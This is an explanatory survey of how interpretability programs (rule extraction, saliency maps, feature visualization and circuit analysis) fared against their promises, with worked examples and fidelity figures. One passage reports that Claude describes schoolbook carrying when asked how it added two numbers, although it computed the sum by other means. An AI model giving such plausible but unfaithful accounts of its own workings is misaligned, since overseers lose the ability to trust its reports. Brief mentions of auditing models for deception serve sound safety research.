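# How Past Interpretability Research Programs Fared Against Their Promises

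## Background: neural networks and four ways of explaining them

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in human terms, how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Most of their work concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Since the late 1980s they have pursued four broad programs, or lines of work with shared methods and expected benefits: extracting rules from networks, drawing heatmaps over the inputs, generating pictures of what single neurons respond to, and tracing circuits inside the network. Researchers in each program made written promises, for instance that doctors could check a network's diagnoses or that scientists could learn something new from it.

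### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It consists of units, or neurons, in layers. The first layer holds numbers that describe the case at hand, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a patient's cholesterol level. The last layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. Every unit carries a number, its activation. To find it, the computer multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, which belongs to the connection between the two units. It then adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function $f$:

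$$a_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the bias. A common choice of $f$ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1.

Craven (1996) works through a network small enough to follow by hand in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. It has five inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a single output. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the output is 1 whenever the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. If only the first two inputs are 1, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the output is 1. If the fifth is also 1, the total drops to −3, so the output is 0. A reader can see from the weights that the first input is necessary for an output of 1, the fourth has no effect, and the fifth lowers the total, and can describe the whole network with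 three if-then rules.

In a real network, training sets the weights, rather than a person picking them by hand. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the cost would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the cost, then repeats the process. Training is meant to reduce error, and nothing in the procedure requires a unit to represent something a person would recognize.

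People cannot read a network's weights as reasons for its output, partly because there are so many of them. Craven noted that typical networks of the mid-1990s already had hundreds or thousands. Hidden units also combine inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. The same blood reading might raise the estimated risk for one patient and lower it for another. It is also hard to name what a hidden unit represents, because a network often spreads one familiar property over many units, while each unit helps represent many properties. Researchers now call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

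### One output or the whole model

A patient may want to know why a network flagged her scan, which requires explaining one output. A hospital considering buying the network needs an explanation of the whole model, because it wants to know how the network will behave on future scans. Craven observed that in some fields, explaining individual outputs is enough.

Methods differ in which kind of explanation they offer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a widely used method called LIME, which makes small changes to a single input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only near that input, so even if it is accurate there, it may not apply to the next patient.

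All four programs try to explain a network after it has been trained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should instead use models that are simple enough to read. Rudin's main example is a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that is calculated from more than 130 factors and widely used in US courts.

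### Faithfulness and plausibility

Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. If a user asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model instead used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit, and then combined them. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

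The reply is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two and, in most papers, did not state which one they were evaluating. In the addition example, though, the evidence against Claude's explanation came from another interpretability method, which by Anthropic's account captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts.

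An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove the model's answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what drove the answers. A study in which people do better with explanations therefore does not show that the explanations were faithful.

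An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. In an example from Rudin, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model that relied on race could reproduce most of the predictions. As an explanation of the first model, it would have high fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same answer, but it would wrongly attribute the predictions to race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

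Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

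No explanation shorter than the model can be perfectly faithful, because it leaves something out and so will be wrong somewhere. Rudin agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg on this, but they draw opposite conclusions. For Rudin, if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, neither it nor the model it explains can be trusted. Jacovi and Goldberg argue, in effect, that every method would fail this standard, since a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, and they apply the same tests to supposedly readable models. Their standard is more useful for judging a whole program, provided that the faithfulness required depends on the stakes of the promised use. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for generating hypotheses may be unacceptable in a courtroom.

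### The four programs

Rule extraction produces a list of rules, or a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the input), that imitates a neural network. It developed alongside expert systems, which were programs that imitated a specialist's judgment, usually by applying hand-written rules. Getting those rules from the specialist was slow and expensive. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, described a system that learned from examples instead and stored its knowledge as network weights. It still justified its conclusions with if-then rules, and Gallant found it amusing that its knowledge base contained no such rules. Saito and Nakano followed in 1988 with a medical diagnosis system. In the 1990s, Towell and Shavlik also worked on rule extraction, as did Thrun in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural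 Networks with Distributed Representations*. By 1995 there was enough work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. The term "explainable AI" came much later, around 2016, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces it back to work of this kind.

Saliency maps, which score each pixel for its importance to one prediction, arrived with the deep image-recognition networks of the 2010s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite a 2014 paper by Simonyan and colleagues as an early example, and Fong (2023), in *Directions in Interpretability*, dates the main run of such heatmaps to 2013–2019. *RISE* (2018), one of the later methods, produces separate maps for "bird" and "person" from the same photograph. The general name for this kind of scoring is feature attribution, where a "feature" is one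 part of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table.

Feature visualization dates from nearly the same years (2013–2018 in Fong's chronology), but it is used to study the network's parts instead of its individual outputs. It generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places). Zeiler and Fergus laid the groundwork in 2014, when they inspected a well-known image network and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Chris Olah and colleagues developed the approach in the online journal *Distill* from 2017.

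Circuit analysis came out of that work. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features with understandable connections between them. "Feature" now meant a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's ear. Researchers in this program explain a network by finding circuits, which are subsets of its components and connections that researchers say carry out one identifiable computation. In 2022 and 2023 Olsson, Wang and others looked for circuits in language models. From 2023 researchers also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These features can then serve as the parts of a circuit.

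| Program | Main years | What it usually explains | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | Late 1980s and 1990s | A whole small network | If-then rules or a decision tree |
| Saliency maps | 2013–2019 | One output of an image classifier | A heatmap over the pixels |
| Feature visualization | 2013–2018 | One neuron or channel | An image that strongly activates it |
| Circuit analysis | 2020 onward | One behavior of a network | A set of connected components |

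The approaches did not follow one another as neatly as their dates suggest. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers were already extracting the internal mechanisms of small networks as formal step-by-step machines in 1992, and they think today's search for circuits resembles that work.

### Why the programs are hard to score

Many promises used terms that nobody had clearly defined. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) quotes Zachary Lipton's remark that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning. It also cites a 2017 British parliamentary review in which expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. The lack of clear definitions made progress hard to measure. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik set out to produce comprehensible decision trees in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations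 of Trained Networks*. They conceded that comprehensibility was "problematic to measure" and counted the nodes and symbols in each tree instead. A small tree is probably easier to read than a big one, but the count doesn't show whether any reader understood it. Thirty years later, Barez and colleagues find that researchers still often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility.

The goals also changed. Gallant wanted an expert system that could justify a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues want to know whether understanding a model's internals makes the model safer, for instance by exposing deception. Some safety-minded researchers seek a complete causal account of a model, while others would settle for tools that monitor or steer it. A method can meet its inventors' goal but not the one later researchers set for it, so each promise should be judged by what it said and when it was made.

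The networks being explained also differed greatly in size. Those in Craven and Shavlik's experiments had one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and their largest problem had 64 input features. The heatmaps and visualizations of the 2010s dealt mainly with image classifiers. Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and in 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Rule extraction could have succeeded on the networks of 1995 even if it is no help with a system of Claude's size, so a success in 1995 is weak evidence about anything larger.

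The evidence on the four programs comes from benchmarks, controlled experiments on networks, studies with people and mathematical proofs. It also includes comparisons with rival methods that require few resources, and records of who used the explanations outside the laboratory.

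## What each program promised

Researchers committed themselves to these promises to very different degrees, so not every unmet promise is a failed prediction. Some claimed that a result from their own experiments held widely. Others wrote only that a benefit "may" follow. Many gave a reason for doing the research, such as a doctor's need to check a diagnosis, without quite predicting that their method would meet that need.

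### Rule extraction

Thrun called compact sets of rules a "promising perspective" for making networks easier to understand. Andrews and colleagues warned in 1995 that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation.

Craven and Shavlik made the firmest claims. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a trained network with made-up inputs and grows a decision tree that imitates the network's outputs. They claimed that the trees were accurate, comprehensible and faithful to the network. They also claimed that TREPAN would work on any network, regardless of its design or training method, and that it "scales well to large networks". They acknowledged that in some fields only a very large tree would match the network closely, so TREPAN lets its user cap the size of the tree. They therefore expected trees to be both readable and faithful in many fields, but not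 in all.

They had two reasons for wanting such trees. The first was that, to be confident in a learning system, designers and users "must understand how it arrives at its decisions". This makes understanding a condition for confidence, but it does not predict that people who read a tree will trust the network more, or that they will be right to. The second reason was scientific discovery. A network might pick up a relationship in the data whose importance nobody had recognized, and a readable tree would let people examine it. Confirming this would require a case in which specialists learned something from an extracted tree that later proved correct.

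Some researchers hoped that the extracted rules would work better than the network. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, matched a network's weights against templates that each stood for a symbolic expression. They wrote that in some domains a symbolic description "may lead to more robust generalization", meaning better answers on new cases. This hope is in tension with the promise of fidelity, because rules that correct the network's mistakes describe its behavior less accurately.

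The promise with the highest stakes was about safety. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay observed that networks had become limited in safety-critical fields because they could not justify their answers, and argued that extracted rules could provide the justification. If they were right about the cause, organizations with good extraction methods should have started using networks where they had refused to before. Two decades after the first wave of papers, *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) still listed hazard mitigation, traceability, fault tolerance, and verification and validation among the uses of extracted rules. Verification is a demanding use because an engineer who checks the rules instead of the network will miss any fault that the rules don't reproduce.

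### Saliency maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the first saliency maps for deep networks and made a modest promise, that the maps could be used to find objects in photographs. Each map showed how fast the network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed slightly. A map could show roughly where the dog was even though the network had learned only from labels for whole photographs, so nobody would have to outline dogs by hand for the training set.

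By 2016 the promises were about trust. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, which introduced LIME that year, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued that people will not use a model they do not trust. They claimed that LIME's explanations were faithful in the neighborhood of the input and helped people decide whether to rely on a prediction, choose between two models, improve a poor model, and see why a model did not deserve trust. They backed these claims with experiments, some simulated and some with people, so they were promising to extend results they had already seen on a small scale.

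Selvaraju and colleagues made similar claims in *Grad-CAM* (2016) about a heatmap method that takes its gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. They said the maps were more faithful than those of earlier methods, exposed biases in the training data, and helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. They also set out what explanations should do as AI improves. While a system is weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find its failures. Once it is about as good, they should help users trust it to the right degree. Selvaraju and colleagues hoped that systems much better than people, few of which existed yet, could use explanations to teach people to make better decisions.

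Sundararajan, Taly and Yan took a different route in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They thought it was hard to tell from experiments whether a strange-looking attribution came from a bad method or from a strange model. So they wrote down conditions that any good method should satisfy, and designed one, Integrated Gradients, that provably satisfies them. It compares the input with a reference input, such as an all-black image. Two of the conditions are central:

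- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the reference input differ in one feature only (here, one part of the input) and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: if two networks give the same output for every possible input, the method must give them the same scores.

The scores also add up exactly to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the reference input. These are mathematical guarantees, so experiments can test only whether a method with these properties is useful. The paper said its method could help people debug networks, extract rules from them and engage with them better. The second condition also limits what such a method can reveal, because two networks that reach identical answers by different internal steps will get the same scores.

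### DARPA's goals

The most explicit promises to users came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which funded the Explainable AI program. DARPA described the program in a 2016 call for proposals and launched it in May 2017, with work scheduled until 2021. In the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the program's manager, Gunning (2017), listed six questions that the AI systems of the day could not answer for users, alongside what users would be able to say once the program succeeded.

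| The user's question | What the user would be able to say |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you'll succeed |
| When do you fail? | I know when you'll fail |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred |

The last answer does not fully address its question, because a user who knows why a system made a mistake may still have no way to fix it. The program seems to have been less committed to correction, since Gunning marked "correctability" as "extra credit" in his list of measures. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account by Gunning and Aha, likewise said that explanations would "perhaps" permit users to correct mistakes.

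The main goal was to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One user Gunning and Aha had in mind was an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity in a mass of video and text, often wrongly, and who must decide which items to report. Another was an operator who sends out autonomous vehicles and must know which missions they can handle. Both need to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that made them trust every output more would therefore fail, even if they liked it.

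DARPA also wanted to keep accuracy high. Gunning and Aha thought the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, and illustrated this with a graph that placed deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They called the graph "notional", so it showed their belief about the trade-off, not measurements. The program was meant to produce a range of methods that were easier to explain and still performed well.

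These goals were unusually easy to test, because DARPA planned the tests along with the research. Gunning and Aha wrote that nobody could judge an explanation without seeing how it helped people. DARPA planned to compare users who received explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and with users of a standard system that could not explain itself. Evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, but also their understanding of the system, their performance on the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately, so satisfaction alone would leave most of the promise unmet.

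DARPA funded several approaches to explanation. It paid eleven teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning's slides, a team led by Raytheon BBN planned to use Grad-CAM and label individual neurons. A team at Texas A&M planned to train simple models to mimic deep ones, much as Craven and Shavlik had done with decision trees. The program's success or failure therefore bears on several lines of research.

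### Feature visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert promised less for feature visualization than DARPA did for explanations in general. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), they called it one of the most promising and developed directions in interpretability, but wrote, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They expected people to use it as a building block in combination with other tools.

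Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made one claim that others could test directly. An easy way to study a neuron is to collect the photographs that activate it most, but if these all show baseballs, the neuron might be detecting baseballs or only the stripes of their stitching. They argued that a generated image can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause, because the computer builds the image only from what raises the neuron's activation. If they were right, people who study generated images should be better at predicting what will activate a neuron than people who study photographs.

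### Circuits

Three years later Olah and another group of colleagues made much broader claims in *Zoom In* (2020). They studied an image classifier and proposed that researchers could understand a network in the way biologists understand an organism, by looking closely at its smallest parts. They put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

- *Features*: the basic units of a network are features (here in the internal sense). Each corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of neuron activations in a layer, and researchers can rigorously study and understand it.
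- *Circuits*: weights connect the features to form circuits, and researchers can rigorously study and understand these too.
- *Universality*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

*Zoom In* compared its three claims about neural networks to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survived and the third turned out to be badly wrong, so the authors evidently accepted that one of their own might be wrong too. The paper also named a serious obstacle, polysemantic neurons, which researchers later tried to overcome with sparse autoencoders.

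The first two claims are hard to refute as they stand, since a critic who fails to understand a circuit may not have tried hard enough. "Zoom In" proposes a better test, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. The universality claim is easier to check, because researchers can train several networks and look for the same features in each. It also matters most for how much work the program requires, because if every network had its own features, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

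*Zoom In* is mainly about science. For the benefits to safety, the fullest early statement is second-hand. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in 2019 after conversations with Olah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Hubinger described several ways in which interpretability might help:

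- Developers could audit a finished model before releasing it. If they found that it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and try again. Hubinger compared this to a "mulligan", a second attempt at a golf shot.
- People training a model could give it feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on whether the answer was right.
- A better understanding of networks could change the field, so that developers designed models deliberately instead of by trial and error.
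- People could use a powerful model as a microscope. They would train it, study what it had learned about the world and act on that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the model act.

These goals need very different degrees of success. Someone using a model as a microscope benefits from every true thing they find in it, even if they understand only a small part. An auditor who understands most of a model may still miss the part that makes it dangerous.

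Hubinger also reported that Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be harder, because their concepts would be confused. Olah expected models near human ability to be easier again, since they would have learned clear concepts like the ones people use. Models far beyond human ability might have alien concepts that are hard to follow. The hopes for auditing depended partly on this forecast, because powerful models most need an audit.

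### The promises as testable claims

Some of these promises need more precise wording before they can be tested. Craven and Shavlik did not define a "large" network, so in claim 2 the word means large for the mid-1990s. Where researchers gave only a motivation, the table states the prediction it implies. The label "Goal" marks what DARPA set out to achieve.

| No. | Program | Claim | Made by | Kind |
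|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule extraction | A tree small enough to read gives the same answers as the network on nearly all new cases, in many fields | Craven and Shavlik | Claim |
| 2 | Rule extraction | The method works on large networks of any design | Craven and Shavlik | Claim |
| 3 | Rule extraction | People who read the rules gain well-founded confidence in the network | Craven and Shavlik | Motivation |
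| 4 | Rule extraction | Specialists learn something new and true about their field from the rules | Craven and Shavlik | Hope |
| 5 | Rule extraction | In some fields, the rules are right more often than the network on new cases | Alexander and Mozer | Hope |
| 6 | Rule extraction | Organizations adopt networks for safety-critical work because rules justify the outputs | D'Avila Garcez and colleagues | Motivation |
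| 7 | Saliency maps and other feature attribution | The scores faithfully reflect what the trained network computes | Ribeiro and colleagues; Selvaraju and colleagues | Claim |
| 8 | Saliency maps and other feature attribution | People who see the explanations are better at choosing between models and at deciding which outputs to trust | Ribeiro and colleagues; Selvaraju and colleagues | Claim |
| 9 | Saliency maps and other feature attribution | People use the explanations to find and repair faults in a model | Ribeiro and colleagues; Sundararajan and colleagues | Claim |
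| 10 | Several (DARPA) | Users with explanations can predict when a system will succeed or fail, and perform better with it | Gunning and Aha | Goal |
| 11 | Several (DARPA) | Models that are easier to explain remain highly accurate | Gunning and Aha | Goal |
| 12 | Several (DARPA) | Users can correct a system's errors | Gunning | Hope |
| 13 | Feature visualization | Generated images show what causes a neuron to activate better than photographs do | Olah and colleagues (2017) | Claim |
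| 14 | Circuit analysis | Researchers understand features and circuits well enough to predict the effect of editing them | Olah and colleagues (2020) | Speculative claim |
| 15 | Circuit analysis | Similar features and circuits form in different networks | Olah and colleagues (2020) | Speculative claim |
| 16 | Circuit analysis | Auditors can find dangerous behavior in a model before its release | Hubinger, on Olah's views | Hope |
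| 17 | Circuit analysis | Developers use what they learn from interpretability to design and train better models | Hubinger, on Olah's views | Hope |
| 18 | Circuit analysis | People gain new knowledge about the world by studying the inside of a model | Hubinger, on Olah's views | Hope |

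## Rule extraction: agreement between rules and network

Fidelity is the easiest of rule extraction's promises to measure. A researcher runs the rules and the network on the same test cases, ideally ones not used in training or extraction, and counts how often they agree. Accuracy instead compares answers with the truth, so rules with perfect fidelity would still be wrong whenever the network was wrong.

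Researchers in the 1990s extracted rules mainly by reading them from the weights of individual units or by ignoring the weights and learning them from the network's outputs.

### Reading rules from the weights

A unit turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). If each input is either on or off, one can describe the unit by listing every combination of inputs that is enough to turn it on. Such lists soon become unmanageable. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

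Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many of these rules were variations on one pattern, in which any few members of a group of inputs would do. Their M-of-N method searches for that pattern in six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming weights by size, merging the closest groups until all are at least 0.25 apart.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
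3. Drop any group that cannot change whether the unit turns on, or that never does so on the training examples.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps have altered the network.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify the rule to "at least M of these N conditions".

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 5 and five inputs with weights 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.4. The first three weights form a group with an average of 3.0, and the other two form a group with an average of 0.3. Using these averages, one strong input gives at most 3.6 even with both weak inputs added, which is too little, while two strong inputs give at least 6, which is enough. The weak group never affects whether the total reaches the threshold, so the method drops it and produces the rule "at least 2 of inputs 1, 2 and 3". Without the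 M-of-N form, this would take three rules, one for each pair of inputs, and a 5-of-10 rule would take 252.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. One was to recognize promoters, the short sequences where a cell starts reading a gene. The other was to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. On the training examples, the rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for boundaries. Overall agreement was high because both the network and the rules were usually right. On the examples that the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for boundaries. These lower figures probably rest on few cases, since networks make few errors on their own training examples, but they matter more for finding a network's faults with rules.

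On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. For gene boundaries they were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik thought extraction removed weak connections that had picked up accidental patterns in the training data. In artificial problems with known solutions, extraction usually recovered the full solution from fewer training examples than the network needed. This supports the hope that rules might outperform the network (claim 5), but the advantage partly reflected poor training. The rules were more accurate than the networks in an earlier promoter test, but not after Towell and Shavlik trained the networks better.

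The method also depended on an unusual kind of network. Towell and Shavlik had built their networks from biologists' rules, so each unit started with a name and the weights started in groups. Craven notes that the method did not produce small, accurate sets of rules from ordinary networks. He got it to work on them by adding a training penalty that pulled the weights into groups. On two tasks, the resulting rules were three or four percentage points less accurate than the networks. For one of these tasks, predicting stress in English words from their spelling, the average rule set contained 662 conditions.

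### Growing a tree from the network's answers

TREPAN never looks at the weights. Craven and Shavlik used the network as an "oracle" to classify any case TREPAN generates, and the tree grows from a single node (a point in the tree that cases pass through). At each step TREPAN expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Here, reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those cases. If 40% of cases reach a node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the node's score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. A node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% has a score of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

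TREPAN expands a node by choosing a question that separates the network's classes well. It uses at least 1,000 cases that fit the answers given so far, generating new ones if the training data has too few. It fills in their remaining features at random, with each value as likely as it is in the training data. It then finds the best single yes-or-no question and tries adding conditions to it, which can produce an M-of-N question such as "does the patient have at least two of these three symptoms?"

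TREPAN ends a branch when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the cases reaching it belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a decision tree directly from the data. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognize promoters in DNA, recognize DNA that codes for proteins, and predict the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The last column of the table is calculated from their published averages.

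| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Share of the network's errors that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | about 83% |

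A compact tree that imitates a network can therefore be more accurate than a tree learned from the data alone. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and significantly so in statistical terms on all but promoters. One likely reason is that C4.5 splits the training examples at every question and has few left near the bottom of the tree, while TREPAN can generate more. When Craven later restricted TREPAN to the training examples, its fidelity fell on three of six tasks. It rose on a fourth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where the features depended on one another and the randomly generated cases were misleading. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* recommended using any accurate black-box model as an oracle when someone needs rules.

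Craven chose the six tasks for his 1996 tests, including these four, because networks outperformed decision trees on them. The results therefore don't show that extraction usually beats learning a tree directly. On one of the six tasks, predicting word stress, an improved tree learner that also used M-of-N questions still beat TREPAN, by 85.3% to 83.9%.

### What fidelity leaves out

The promoter tree has 85.7% fidelity, which means it disagrees with the network on one case in seven. This disagreement rate is higher than the network's own error rate in classifying DNA, which is below one in ten.

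The tree also misses most of the network's mistakes. When there are only two possible answers and the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. This makes it possible to work out how often both are wrong:

$$\text{both wrong} = \frac{\text{network errors} + \text{tree errors} - \text{disagreements}}{2}$$

For promoters, the tree and the network are both wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75% of all cases, or about 40% of the network's errors. For heart disease, both are wrong on 13.9% of all cases, or about 90% of the network's errors. The heart disease tree is therefore a fairly good guide to where its network fails, while someone who relied on the promoter tree would miss more than half of its network's errors. The fidelity scores, 94.1% for heart disease and 85.7% for promoters, understate this difference.

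Some disagreements between the rules and the network have little effect on results. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that controlled simulated elevators, which other researchers had trained without planning to extract rules. A tree with only four questions matched 89% to 92% of the network's decisions to stop or continue. Most of the disagreements came when the network rated the two options almost equally, so choosing the other one would have made little difference. Craven also extracted a tree from a network that forecast exchange rates. The tree matched only about 80% of the network's up-or-down forecasts, but trading on its forecasts would have earned roughly the same profit as trading on the network's.

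Test cases cannot show what happens on untested inputs. Proving that a rule always holds is a harder mathematical problem, which *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies.

### Were the rules readable?

Craven and Shavlik counted an average of 9 to 12 questions in TREPAN's trees, compared with 11 to 155 in C4.5's. But a single M-of-N question can contain many conditions. When each condition is counted as a symbol, TREPAN's trees were much simpler than C4.5's for protein-coding DNA, about the same for votes, slightly more complex for heart disease and twice as complex for promoters. In Craven's 1996 tests, which allowed up to 31 questions, the promoter trees averaged about 12 questions but more than 100 conditions, compared with 7 for C4.5. These experiments support only part of claim 1. They produced small trees with fairly high fidelity but did not establish that people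 could understand them.

Towell and Shavlik looked at individual rules as well as counting them, and admitted that their promoter rules were "somewhat murky". Some rules required the reader to count matching DNA letters, multiply the counts by different weights and compare the total with a threshold. The trained network had, however, learned to ignore the conditions about the twist of the DNA in the biologists' original rules. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist mattered less than one hypothesis suggested. This is only modest support for the hope that specialists would learn from extracted rules (claim 4), because a program that revised the original rules without using a network dropped the same conditions.

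### Deep networks

Reading rules from weights is harder in networks with more layers. Each hidden unit needs a rule based on the layer below, and errors in the lower rules carry into the layers above. The hidden units also lack obvious names, partly because of the distributed representations Thrun warned about in 1995.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested M-of-N rules on each layer of several image classifiers. They searched for the rule $R$ with the lowest value of

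$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\,C(R)$$

$E$ is the rule's error rate in predicting whether a unit is on, $C$ is the rule's complexity, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for complexity. For one first-layer unit, the most accurate rule was 5-of-13. A mild penalty reduced it to 3-of-4 and increased the error by about 70%. A heavy penalty reduced it to a single condition, with five times the original error.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each rule the network's actual values from the layer below, so errors could not build up across layers. Even so, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate for a hidden unit. They concluded that rule extraction might not work as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but acknowledged that a more thorough search might find better rules.

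The last layer was much easier to describe, with simple rules matching its outputs 98.7% to 99.9% of the time on three sets of images. But these rules refer to hidden units in the layer before, which was the hardest layer to describe in two of the networks. A reader might learn that three particular units together indicate the digit 7 without learning what any of them responds to. The result also depended on training, since Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no accurate rules of any complexity for the last layer of a network whose earlier layers had first learned to reconstruct images. Their abstract nevertheless lists such networks among the successes.

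Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, applied rule extraction to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They wrote rules for internal features that sparse autoencoders had found, but only in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. A typical rule had the form "a Canadian city, then later 'speaks', makes 'English' more likely". About 100 such rules described most features well, but features in later layers needed more rules and the fit was worse. The test was also fairly easy, because for each feature the rules only had to distinguish the 100 passages that activated it most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all. The test did not include weak activations.

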